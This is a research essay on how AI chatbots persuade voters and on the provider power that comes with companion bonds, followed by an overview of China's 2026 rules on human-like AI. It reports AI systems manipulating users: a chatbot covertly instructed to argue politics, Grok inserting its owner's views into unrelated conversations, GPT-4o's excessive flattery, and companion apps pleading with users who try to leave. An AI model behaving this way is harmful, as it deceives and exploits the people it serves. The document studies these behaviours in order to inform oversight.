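Newer models have had larger effects on opinion than campaign advertisements in some comparisons. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The AI's effect on opposition to a higher minimum wage was about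 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an advertisement. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Unlike the *Science* study, these experiments found no overall advantage in telling the AI to rely on information. That instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models much less so.

The comparison with advertising favors the AI in one respect, because the video lasted a minute at most, whereas a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can also show its video to people who never asked to see it. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports estimates from earlier experiments that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But it also reports that traditional methods are currently easier to use on a large scale.

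AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes and then had the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

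The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI might therefore affect an election by getting one side's supporters to vote, without changing anybody's mind. But signing a petition takes a minute, and these people had just finished talking about it, whereas voting takes more effort and usually happens days or weeks after any conversation.

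### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot as they like and its provider has secretly told it to persuade them. They built their own platform, with web search and voice like commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

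Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. The 1,422 people in the first group had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was supposed to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation. The other two groups had the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, the 632 people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

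| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion on a three-question scale | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Margin of error | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item ($1,500 a month for every adult) | 1 point | 21 points |
| Margin of error | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about UBI in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 21 points don't contradict the 10 points in the *Science* study, because the two figures measure different things. The 21 points reflect how many people crossed the cutoff between yes and no, and someone close to the cutoff can cross it with only a slight change of opinion. On the five-point scale that participants used, the open conversation moved them by about half a point, or 12% of the scale's range.

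Covert argument had so little effect partly because few conversations included it. The AI mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument, so the researchers changed the platform for everyone. They added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic and financial topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60%. The other 40% never encountered the argument, even though the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. UBI was also an easy subject to raise, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

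But the argument also had little effect on people who did encounter it. The estimated effect was about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings for UBI went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is easy to ignore, and any effect may fade within days. Among people who'd had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was about 0.10 SD, though the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance or randomize it.

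An earlier test on the same platform suggests that the topic of conversation matters more than whether the AI hides its purpose. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the AI. They secretly instructed it to tell some participants that social media benefits mental health, and to give the rest a balanced account. Opinions in the two groups differed by 0.17 SD that week, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about UBI. The AI's purpose was hidden in both tests, but in the social media test people were already discussing the subject. The difference shrank to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was too small to distinguish from zero by the end of the trial, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction.

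The covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 and 0.13 SD) and was less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD), but didn't use it any less during the trial. A provider could raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice, as they did when xAI's Grok began bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations in 2025.

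The trial may understate or overstate the effect. It may understate it because the researchers only gave ordinary models an instruction, while a determined provider could train a model to persuade. Participants also knew that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The trial may overstate the effect because the researchers paid people to use the platform, steered them towards economic topics and picked an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change.

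### From opinions to votes

The simplest calculation has two terms:

shift in the total vote = share of voters who use the AI × shift among those users

Suppose a provider's AI reaches 30% of voters, which is plausible because 44% of American adults already use ChatGPT. If the provider covertly uses it to argue for one side of a ballot measure and shifts its users' vote by 1 point, the overall vote shifts by 0.3 points. The margin of error for the overall shift runs from about −0.5 to 1.1 points, so the effort might achieve nothing or even backfire slightly.

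If a tenth of those users, or 3% of all voters, have an open conversation about the measure and move by 21 points, overall support moves by 0.6 points. That would turn a tie into 50.6% to 49.4%, so it would decide only a very close vote. The 3% also happens to be roughly the share of adults online who both use AI for companionship and have asked it about their vote.

Both figures assume that everyone responds like the participants in the trial, who each heard arguments against their own view. A real provider would push everyone in the same direction, including people who already agreed with it and could not be moved further. The first experiment by Chen and colleagues models this better, because everyone who discussed an issue heard the same side. Its effects of 14 and 20 points imply a shift of 0.4 to 0.6 points in the total. No similar check exists for covert argument, but the same reasoning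 suggests that 0.3 is too high.

If two fifths of an open conversation's effect lasts for a month, a shift of 0.6 points in early October would shrink to about 0.25 points by election day. Velez and colleagues cancelled their follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small, so they can't say how long it lasted.

It's also uncertain whether a tenth of users would put up with such a conversation if nobody paid them. In the researchers' test, software that predicts which replies people will like scored openly persuasive replies well below covertly persuasive ones.

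Getting supporters to vote could matter as much as changing minds. If the same AI reminded only one side's supporters to vote, they made up half of its users, and the reminder raised their turnout by 1 percentage point, the extra votes would equal 0.15% of the electorate. The 1-point increase is illustrative, because the petition experiments did not measure turnout.

### Why a policy may move more than a candidate

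Few Americans have a settled opinion on UBI, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas. A voter who hears a good argument about it has few existing views to weigh against it and no clear party position to follow. In a presidential race, the same voter already knows both candidates, probably feels loyal to one party and hears the opposing case every day, so anything an AI adds is a small part of what the voter knows.

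The American results in *Nature* fit this explanation. A conversation moved opinions on a Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by 10 to 14 points, but ratings of Trump and Harris by only 2 to 4. If votes for a candidate moved a quarter as far as opinions on UBI, an open conversation with 3% of voters would shift the total by about 0.15 points instead of 0.6.

The ten-point shifts in Canada and Poland show that voters' preferences between candidates are not always so hard to change. The size of the effect may depend on how much voters already know and how strongly they identify with a party. If so, the effect in local contests and party primaries should be closer to that for the psychedelics measure than to that in a presidential election, because voters often know little about the candidates and, in a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party.

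### Whether a bond makes people easier to persuade

A bond would increase an AI's influence if people gave its arguments more weight or talked to it about politics more often.

The best-known evidence that attachment to a public figure can change votes comes from Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama before the 2008 Democratic primaries. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, the economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore compared counties where her magazine and the books she recommended sold well with counties where they did not. Obama did better where she was more popular, although her popularity had not predicted his results in an earlier election. They estimated that the endorsement brought him about a million votes.

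The effect of Winfrey's endorsement was large, and it came from the kind of one-sided attachment that television audiences had long formed. But this was a primary, so voters couldn't rely on party loyalty to choose a candidate, and the endorsement received enormous publicity. County figures also can't show why people changed their vote. Some fans may have followed Winfrey out of affection, while others may have learned from her that a fairly new candidate was worth considering. An AI would lack her public reputation and press coverage, but it could answer a user's objections one by one.

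Studies of chatbots provide only limited evidence. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested what happened when a social chatbot's false claim was corrected. When the chatbot corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves and liked it more changed their beliefs more. This link was significantly weaker when an expert made the correction. That would be expected if a bond leads people to give extra weight to what the AI itself says. But the study's statistics imply that only about 34 people heard the chatbot correct itself. The study also did not assign how much people liked the chatbot, so the link may exist because people who readily open up to a chatbot also readily believe it.

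*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) varied rapport experimentally by giving some people a short icebreaker chat before a discussion of eating habits. The icebreaker increased attitude change when a second AI in the discussion was persuaded, but made no significant difference when the second AI kept its position. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reviews whether people are easier to sway when a chatbot seems human, and finds little direct evidence. In one study it cites, the chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in belief better than its perceived consciousness did. If that holds for politics, an assistant that seems intelligent but has no personality might persuade people as well as a companion they love.

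In the month-long British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a warm AI made people slightly more reliant on it, by about 3 points out of 100 on a measure that included acting on its advice. Talking about personal matters instead of politics increased reliance more, by nearly 9 points. A month with a warm AI also made people more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. So repeated contact can change an opinion even when one conversation doesn't detectably change it. However, this opinion was about AI, and the warm version had claimed feelings and experiences all month, so the finding doesn't show whether it could change opinions on political issues such as taxes.

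Only the field experiment tested trust and covert political persuasion over several weeks. Participants who trusted the platform at the start moved by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD. The difference is nearly threefold, but the estimates are so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. More importantly, participants were not selected for attachment. They had used the platform for four weeks, partly for money, and few would have minded losing it. Someone who has confided in the same AI every night for three years might respond quite differently.

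No experiment has tested political persuasion on people with a primary bond, so any value for what a bond adds is an assumption. The table is for the provider that reaches 30% of voters, with the share of its users who have a primary bond set to *b*. This is a high estimate, because *b* covers only ages 20 to 39 and older people form fewer such bonds. In the covert column, a bond doubles the effect of covert argument. In the open column, a bond does not change the effect of a conversation, but half of bonded users have an open political conversation with the AI, compared with a tenth of other users.

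| Scenario | Users with a primary bond | Shift from covert argument | Shift from open conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonds | 0% | 0.30 points | 0.6 points |
| Low | 3% | 0.31 points | 0.7 points |
| Middle | 10% | 0.33 points | 0.9 points |
| High | 30% | 0.39 points | 1.4 points |

Even if bonded people were twice as easy to persuade covertly, the total effect would barely change, because most users have no bond and the starting effect is small. How often people discuss politics with the AI matters more. Many people talk about the news with whoever they are closest to, so someone whose closest relationship is with an AI may talk about the news with it. *Tailored to you* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In that study, 992 people sought advice from AI models every day for five days, and how they asked for advice and shared information differed depending on whether the AI was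 personalised.

If a bond displaces friends or a partner, the user also hears fewer people disagree with the AI, which could have an effect that none of these experiments would detect. Participants went back to their families and colleagues afterwards, which may be one reason so much of the measured effect wore off.

### What a warning does

The simplest protection researchers have tested is warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI that argued about housing policy or one of fifteen other political topics. Some first read a short warning that developers or others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error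 from 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference. The warning did not noticeably reduce general trust in AI, so people seem to have become more careful about political arguments without rejecting everything a chatbot told them.

If warnings worked equally well outside the experiment, the 0.6-point shift from open conversations would fall to about 0.3. But participants read the warning just before talking with an AI they had no relationship with. A user who sees the same notice every evening may stop reading it, and a user who thinks of the AI as a partner may decide that the warning doesn't apply to it. In the high scenario, a warning that worked on everyone would cut the shift from 1.4 points to 0.7. If it had no effect on bonded users, the shift would be about 1.2 points.

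## How much power a few providers would hold

The political estimates assumed a provider whose AI reaches 30% of voters, and ChatGPT already reaches a larger share of American adults. Besides arguing about a ballot measure, such a provider can change how someone's AI partner behaves, withdraw the partner, or sell the business along with everything users have told the AI. A company's power depends first on how many of the bonds are with its systems.

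### What the usage figures can show

The best figures come from Pew's February 2026 survey. Gottfried and colleagues give the totals for all adults, and Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the figures by age group.

| Share who ever use it | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 55% |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 34% |
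| Copilot | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| Character.AI | 3% | 7% | 3% |

The first column adds up to 116% of adults, although only 49% use any chatbot, because the average user has tried two or three of them. These figures are therefore not market shares. Dividing ChatGPT's 44% by 116% would give it 38% of the market, while dividing by 49% gives 90%, the share of chatbot users who ever use ChatGPT. Neither result measures its share of bonds. For example, a man who uses ChatGPT at work, Gemini for recipes and Character.AI for company every night appears in three rows, but at most one of the three is his closest relationship.

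Other evidence suggests that most bonds are with general assistants. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 68% had used a general assistant for company or emotional support, and 5% had used an AI designed for companionship. Only a third of participants had used AI for these purposes, so the 68% must be a share of that third.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, found a more extreme pattern. Relationships with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system came up in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika users have their own forums, so the real gap is probably smaller.

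No survey has asked people with a primary bond which system it is with, so the worked example assumes that one provider holds half of the bonds among the about 90 million Americans aged 20 to 39. A single decision by that provider could change the closest relationship of 1.35 million people in the low scenario, 4.5 million in the middle and 13.5 million in the high.

Counting apps can also make the market look more competitive than it is, because rival apps may depend on the same model supplier. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that Character.AI stopped developing its own models and came to rely on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that another app, Janitor AI, lost access to a model because of the supplier's terms.

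### Why separate friends are different

Human friends are often biased too, but not all in the same direction. Suppose a million people each ask whoever they are closest to about a ballot measure, and the answer changes each person's chance of voting yes by one percentage point. If about half the friends favor yes and half favor no, their effects almost cancel out. If everyone asks the same AI and it favors yes, the measure gains 10,000 votes on average.

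| Whom the million people ask | Net change in votes |
|---|---|
| Separate friends, each leaning at random | About 10 |
| Separate friends, 60% of whom lean the same way | 2,000 |
| Five equally popular AIs, each leaning at random | 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 |
| One AI | 10,000 |

The second row is more realistic for human friends, since people in the same town hear the same news and tend to share opinions, so their biases only partly cancel. Competition among five providers helps, but much less than having a million separate advisers. It would help even less if the five trained their models on similar material and ended up with similar biases.

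The more important difference is that a provider can change a million AI companions in one afternoon, which nobody can do with human friends. This also lets the provider correct mistakes quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days.

### Replika changes its companions

In early 2023 the companion app Replika offered erotic roleplay to subscribers. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide. Companions that had responded in kind to users' sexual advances now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let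 people who had joined before February restore the old version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, about half of them in a romantic relationship with their companion. That suggests over a million people had a romance at stake. But only subscribers had the erotic feature, and the study does not report how many users subscribed. Some non-paying users also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

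The study compared posts in Replika's Reddit communities during January and February 2023.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Total posts with mental-health terms | 4 | 63 |
| Total posts mentioning a refund | 3 | 321 |

Much of this increase came from people posting more about everything. The share of posts that were negative rose less, from about 25% to 38%, and posts with mental-health terms were still under 1% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion. The grief was real for those users, but the posts came from only 3,784 people, who can't represent all 2.5 million.

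Two surveys help explain the reaction. Among 101 Replika users recruited through Reddit, the average user felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses. Replika scored 64 out of 100, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite brand at 47. Both groups came from Replika's own communities, where the most attached users are likely to gather.

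The researchers then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Expected mourning was 8 out of 100 if the update left the companion unchanged and 51 if it made the companion cold and uninterested. It was 39 if the companion turned cold but the company offered a way back to the old version.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, describes how OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. After users protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a particular one. Someone who confided in GPT-4o while upset might therefore get an answer from another model.

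On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified this by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It gave no head count, but 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so if the figure also counts people who didn't pay, the share among those who could choose it was higher.

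The protest was large, but the number of people involved is unknown. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, and one person could have written hundreds of them. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that about one post in six concerned coping with model updates and loss. A user who lost access to GPT-4o for a week wrote that "it felt like my heart was ripped from my chest". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found a large difference between Japanese- and English-language reactions to the first removal, so one country's response is a poor guide to another's.

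For some users, the model and the companion were the same individual. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This makes it hard for a company to offer a substitute. OpenAI said user feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. But according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after it removed GPT-4o. Anyone who had moved their companion to GPT-5.1 had to move it again.

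Wu also notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. OpenAI may therefore have meant to reduce some of what users missed. That could be good for users in the long run, but the company made the decision for them.

### Grok brings up South Africa

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated conversations, including some about baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had made similar claims. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and there is no public proof that Musk ordered it. Still, changing a few lines of text was enough to make the chatbot repeat its owner's opinions to people who had asked about something else.

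Nobody has published how many people saw the claims or whether anyone believed them. Nine months later, Pew found that 8% of American adults, or about 20 million people, used Grok, which gives a rough idea of the possible audience. The effect on opinion was probably small, since covert argument achieved little in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

Grok's remarks were also easy to notice because they had nothing to do with the question. The user of an AI partner may already ask it whether to forgive a sister, spend less time online, or believe a news story about the company that runs the AI. A slight bias in those answers would be much harder to spot, and could affect the user's life more than a remark about South Africa. No experiment has tested this on people with a primary bond.

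### Character.AI goes to auction

In February 2025 Character.AI had 20 million monthly users. Its annual revenue rate was roughly $30 million, while running its models cost millions of dollars a month, according to PYMNTS. It also faced lawsuits accusing it of exposing children to harm. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. Kentucky also sued it in January 2026, the first such case by a state according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

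The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its users' conversations were now among the assets it could sell, but selling such data is legally difficult. California requires companies to use personal information in ways consistent with the purposes they disclosed when they collected it, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

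In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed a court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would continue and users' data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. If the platform still had 20 million monthly users, the bid came to about $1.60 each.

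No one has yet measured how users reacted. For an adult whose closest bond is with a Character.AI character, a sale is better than a shutdown because the relationship can go on. But the buyer also gets whatever the user confided under the previous owner, perhaps about an affair or an illness. A user who refuses to let the buyer have those conversations may have to give up the companion.

### How often companies disrupt these relationships

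Do and colleagues listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 20 of them, the platform didn't give users adequate notice. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations or keep using the old version. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the disruptions, money or company circumstances for 11, and ordinary product development for five (one disruption had two reasons).

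For 19 of these events, the researchers used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million posts and comments from the platforms' Reddit communities. Immediately after a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress by about 6%. Suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, though the margin of error included no change. Stress then gradually declined.

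Reactions were worse when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. Compared with other disruptions, such a change multiplied the odds that a post expressed loneliness by a further 1.35 and the odds of suicidal expression by 1.46. Loneliness also rose more when practical help was lacking.

These figures describe what communities posted, not how many people became ill. Distressed users may be more likely than contented ones to post after a change. The researchers also included most events only if users had already complained about them, so an ordinary update would probably cause less distress.

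### The commercial motive to deepen attachment

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra features and advertisements, and all three bring in more if users stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what the apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies. The manipulative replies included "You're leaving already?" and "I exist solely for you".

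| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, sold no extra features and carried no advertisements. This fits a commercial explanation, but the other apps fit it less well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The audit also can't show whether anyone designed the replies. Users create many of the characters on these platforms, and a model may produce clingy lines because clingy characters are common in fiction.

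Such replies do keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds if the AI said it had one more thing to say before they left, and 42 if it pleaded with them not to leave. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the extra messages. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, so a provider that uses them to prolong conversations could eventually lose customers.

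A company can also increase attachment without intending to. Developers often train models on which replies people prefer in a short conversation. But in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found a warm AI less engaging over time and grew more attached to it. Training on those short-term preferences could therefore produce a companion that people enjoy less over time and find harder to leave.

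Providers also have a commercial reason to limit long conversations, which cost them money. In the list by Do and colleagues, seven disruptions limited how much users could talk or how much history they could keep, five of them for commercial reasons. Chai, for example, tried showing only the last 14 days of a conversation. The most profitable users are therefore those who keep paying, even if they don't talk the most. A strong bond makes it easier to raise prices however much the user talks, because the user can't buy the same partner elsewhere.

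The goodbye audit did not cover general assistants, which account for most companionship use. A company that earns most of its money from office work has less reason to make its assistant clingy, though it still has reason to make people prefer its assistant to a rival's.

### Whether users can leave

The usual reply to worries about providers' power, that users will notice a harmful change and go elsewhere, may be only partly right. Users do notice obvious changes, and complaints sometimes work. Replika restored its old version for existing users, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025. But OpenAI retired the model in 2026, when few people were still using it. Even very upset users may be too few to sway a company with hundreds of millions of others.

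Threatening to leave also gives users little leverage if they have a primary bond with an AI. A man who dislikes how Gemini gives recipes can switch to another AI in a minute. If the AI is his partner, switching means losing that partner, which by definition is the loss he would mind most. Providers therefore have the most power over the users they could hurt most. Even casual users might not leave over a subtle change, since covert argument did not reduce use in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

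Some bonds may be easier to move than this suggests. Users in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI advise one another to save the AI's description of its own style and reuse it when the personality drifts. A survey of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate found that, when it closed, they often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. In the four-week study by Hwang and colleagues, people's impressions of a plain chatbot came to resemble their impressions of their own companions.

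Users who want to leave a provider have many alternatives. Do and colleagues found 79 apps on Google Play that could serve as companions and had at least a million downloads each. Competitors should gain when a provider treats its users badly, although nobody seems to have measured how many users switched after any of these episodes. But a new provider can imitate a companion's personality more easily than it can supply years of shared history. Inflection let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations, but most of the platforms in the list offered nothing similar.

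### Running a companion at home

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can keep the same version as long as the equipment works, and no company holds the conversations. This is the only reply that could remove a provider's power over an existing bond rather than limit it.

It works only if the developer releases the model. OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's weights when it withdrew the model from ChatGPT. Outside developers could still pay to use a version from November 2024, but Wu notes that OpenAI had not similarly preserved the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Character.AI's reliance on open models was more promising, since those models can outlive the company. But a user would also need the character's description, the saved conversations and any adjustments the company had made.

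The closest real example is Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, shut down after a funding round collapsed, but released OpenMoxie so that volunteers could keep the robot's basic functions running. Keeping those functions does not necessarily preserve the robot's personality, and families needed some technical help to use OpenMoxie.

Home models suit people who know in advance that they want a companion and can set one up. But people can also grow attached to an assistant they were using for something else. That assistant is probably already running on a company's servers by the time they realise it has become their closest relationship.

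People who run a model at home also lose some protection, because nobody can correct the model remotely if it encourages a delusion or responds badly to a suicidal user. The model keeps any bias from its original training, though the developer can't add new bias later.

### What inspectors could find

Regulators can demand information that users never see. If a provider had written an instruction to argue for a policy, as Velez and colleagues did for their experiment, an inspector with access to the instructions could find it. After the South Africa episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders can check them too. A bias from training is harder to detect because it may not be written down anywhere, so inspectors would need to test how the AI behaves.

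The goodbye audit shows that such testing can be done on a small scale, since two hundred short conversations per app were enough to distinguish Flourish from PolyBuzz. But short tests could miss behaviour that appears only after months of intimacy, or only with users who have nobody else. To check for that behaviour, inspectors would have to read some of the most private records people produce, or build simulated users with long histories.

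Inspection can protect someone with a primary bond to an AI from manipulation more easily than from loss, because a company can meet every safety requirement and still end the relationship that a user values most. The Italian regulator was trying to protect children, but its order led a company to change the AI partners of adults around the world.

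## Choosing rules before the effects are known

Inspectors can find out how an AI companion behaves, but a government still has to decide what to forbid. Acting early risks restricting something harmless, or something that helps lonely people. But by the time the effects are clear, millions of people may already have primary bonds with AIs, and a strict rule would break those bonds.

Suppose the United States banned AI companionship in 2040, and the ban ended every primary bond with an AI among the country's 90 million people aged 20 to 39.

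| Scenario | Bonds the ban would end | People with no partner because of AI | Bonds ended for each such person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.7 million | 135,000 | 20 |
| Middle | 9 million | 1.8 million | 5 |
| High | 27 million | 13.5 million | 2 |

The last column is 1 divided by *d*, so it doesn't depend on how common the bonds are. Even if 30% of young adults had one, a ban would be hard to justify at a displacement rate of 5%. The ratios also make the ban look better than it would be, because some of the people it separated from an AI would never find a human partner.

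At today's estimated bonded share of 2%, the same ban would end about 1.8 million bonds. In the middle scenario, a ban in 2040 would end five times as many, but waiting until then would give researchers 14 years to measure *d*.

### China's Interim Measures

China acted early by issuing Interim Measures on human-like AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the Measures cover services that are open to the public in mainland China, imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt only if they involve no such interaction.

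That condition leaves it unclear whether the rules cover general assistants, which account for most companionship use. A man may start by asking an assistant about spreadsheets and a year later be telling it about his divorce. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed for such cases. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if the AI did two of three things: detected the user's emotions, changed its answers in response, or used a structured empathetic style. The final Measures contain no such test. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the key concepts still need better definitions.

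The duties on dependence protect users of every age. Providers may not cater to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it has to remind the user prominently that the replies come from an AI. The service must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service has to stop promptly and may not try to prolong the conversation.

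The rule on leaving has the best evidence, since experiments have shown that people keep talking when an AI responds to their goodbye by urging them to stay. The reminders look weaker, because someone who sends an AI partner forty short messages a day may never reach the two continuous hours that trigger one, and most people in love with an AI already know it isn't human.

If a user has extreme mood swings, the AI has to respond in a calming way and encourage the user to seek help. If the user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider has to intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Alerting a contact could work worst for the most isolated users, who may have nobody suitable to name.

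The rules for minors are much stricter. Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must also identify minors and offer them a mode that has time limits and lets parents receive safety alerts, block characters and restrict spending. On Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, the minor mode leaves only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers, but children can avoid it by registering with an adult's phone or identity number, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026).

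A provider has to assess its service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, when it adds features or makes major technical changes, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report has to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Just Security points out that the report has no separate category for emotional dependence, so regulators could learn how many hours people spend with an AI without learning how many have a primary bond with one.

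Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts ordinary fines at about $1,500 to $15,000, rising to $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. Large companies will worry more about regulators' power to suspend a service.

### What changed from the draft

The regulator had published a draft in December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation, which makes the changes easy to trace.

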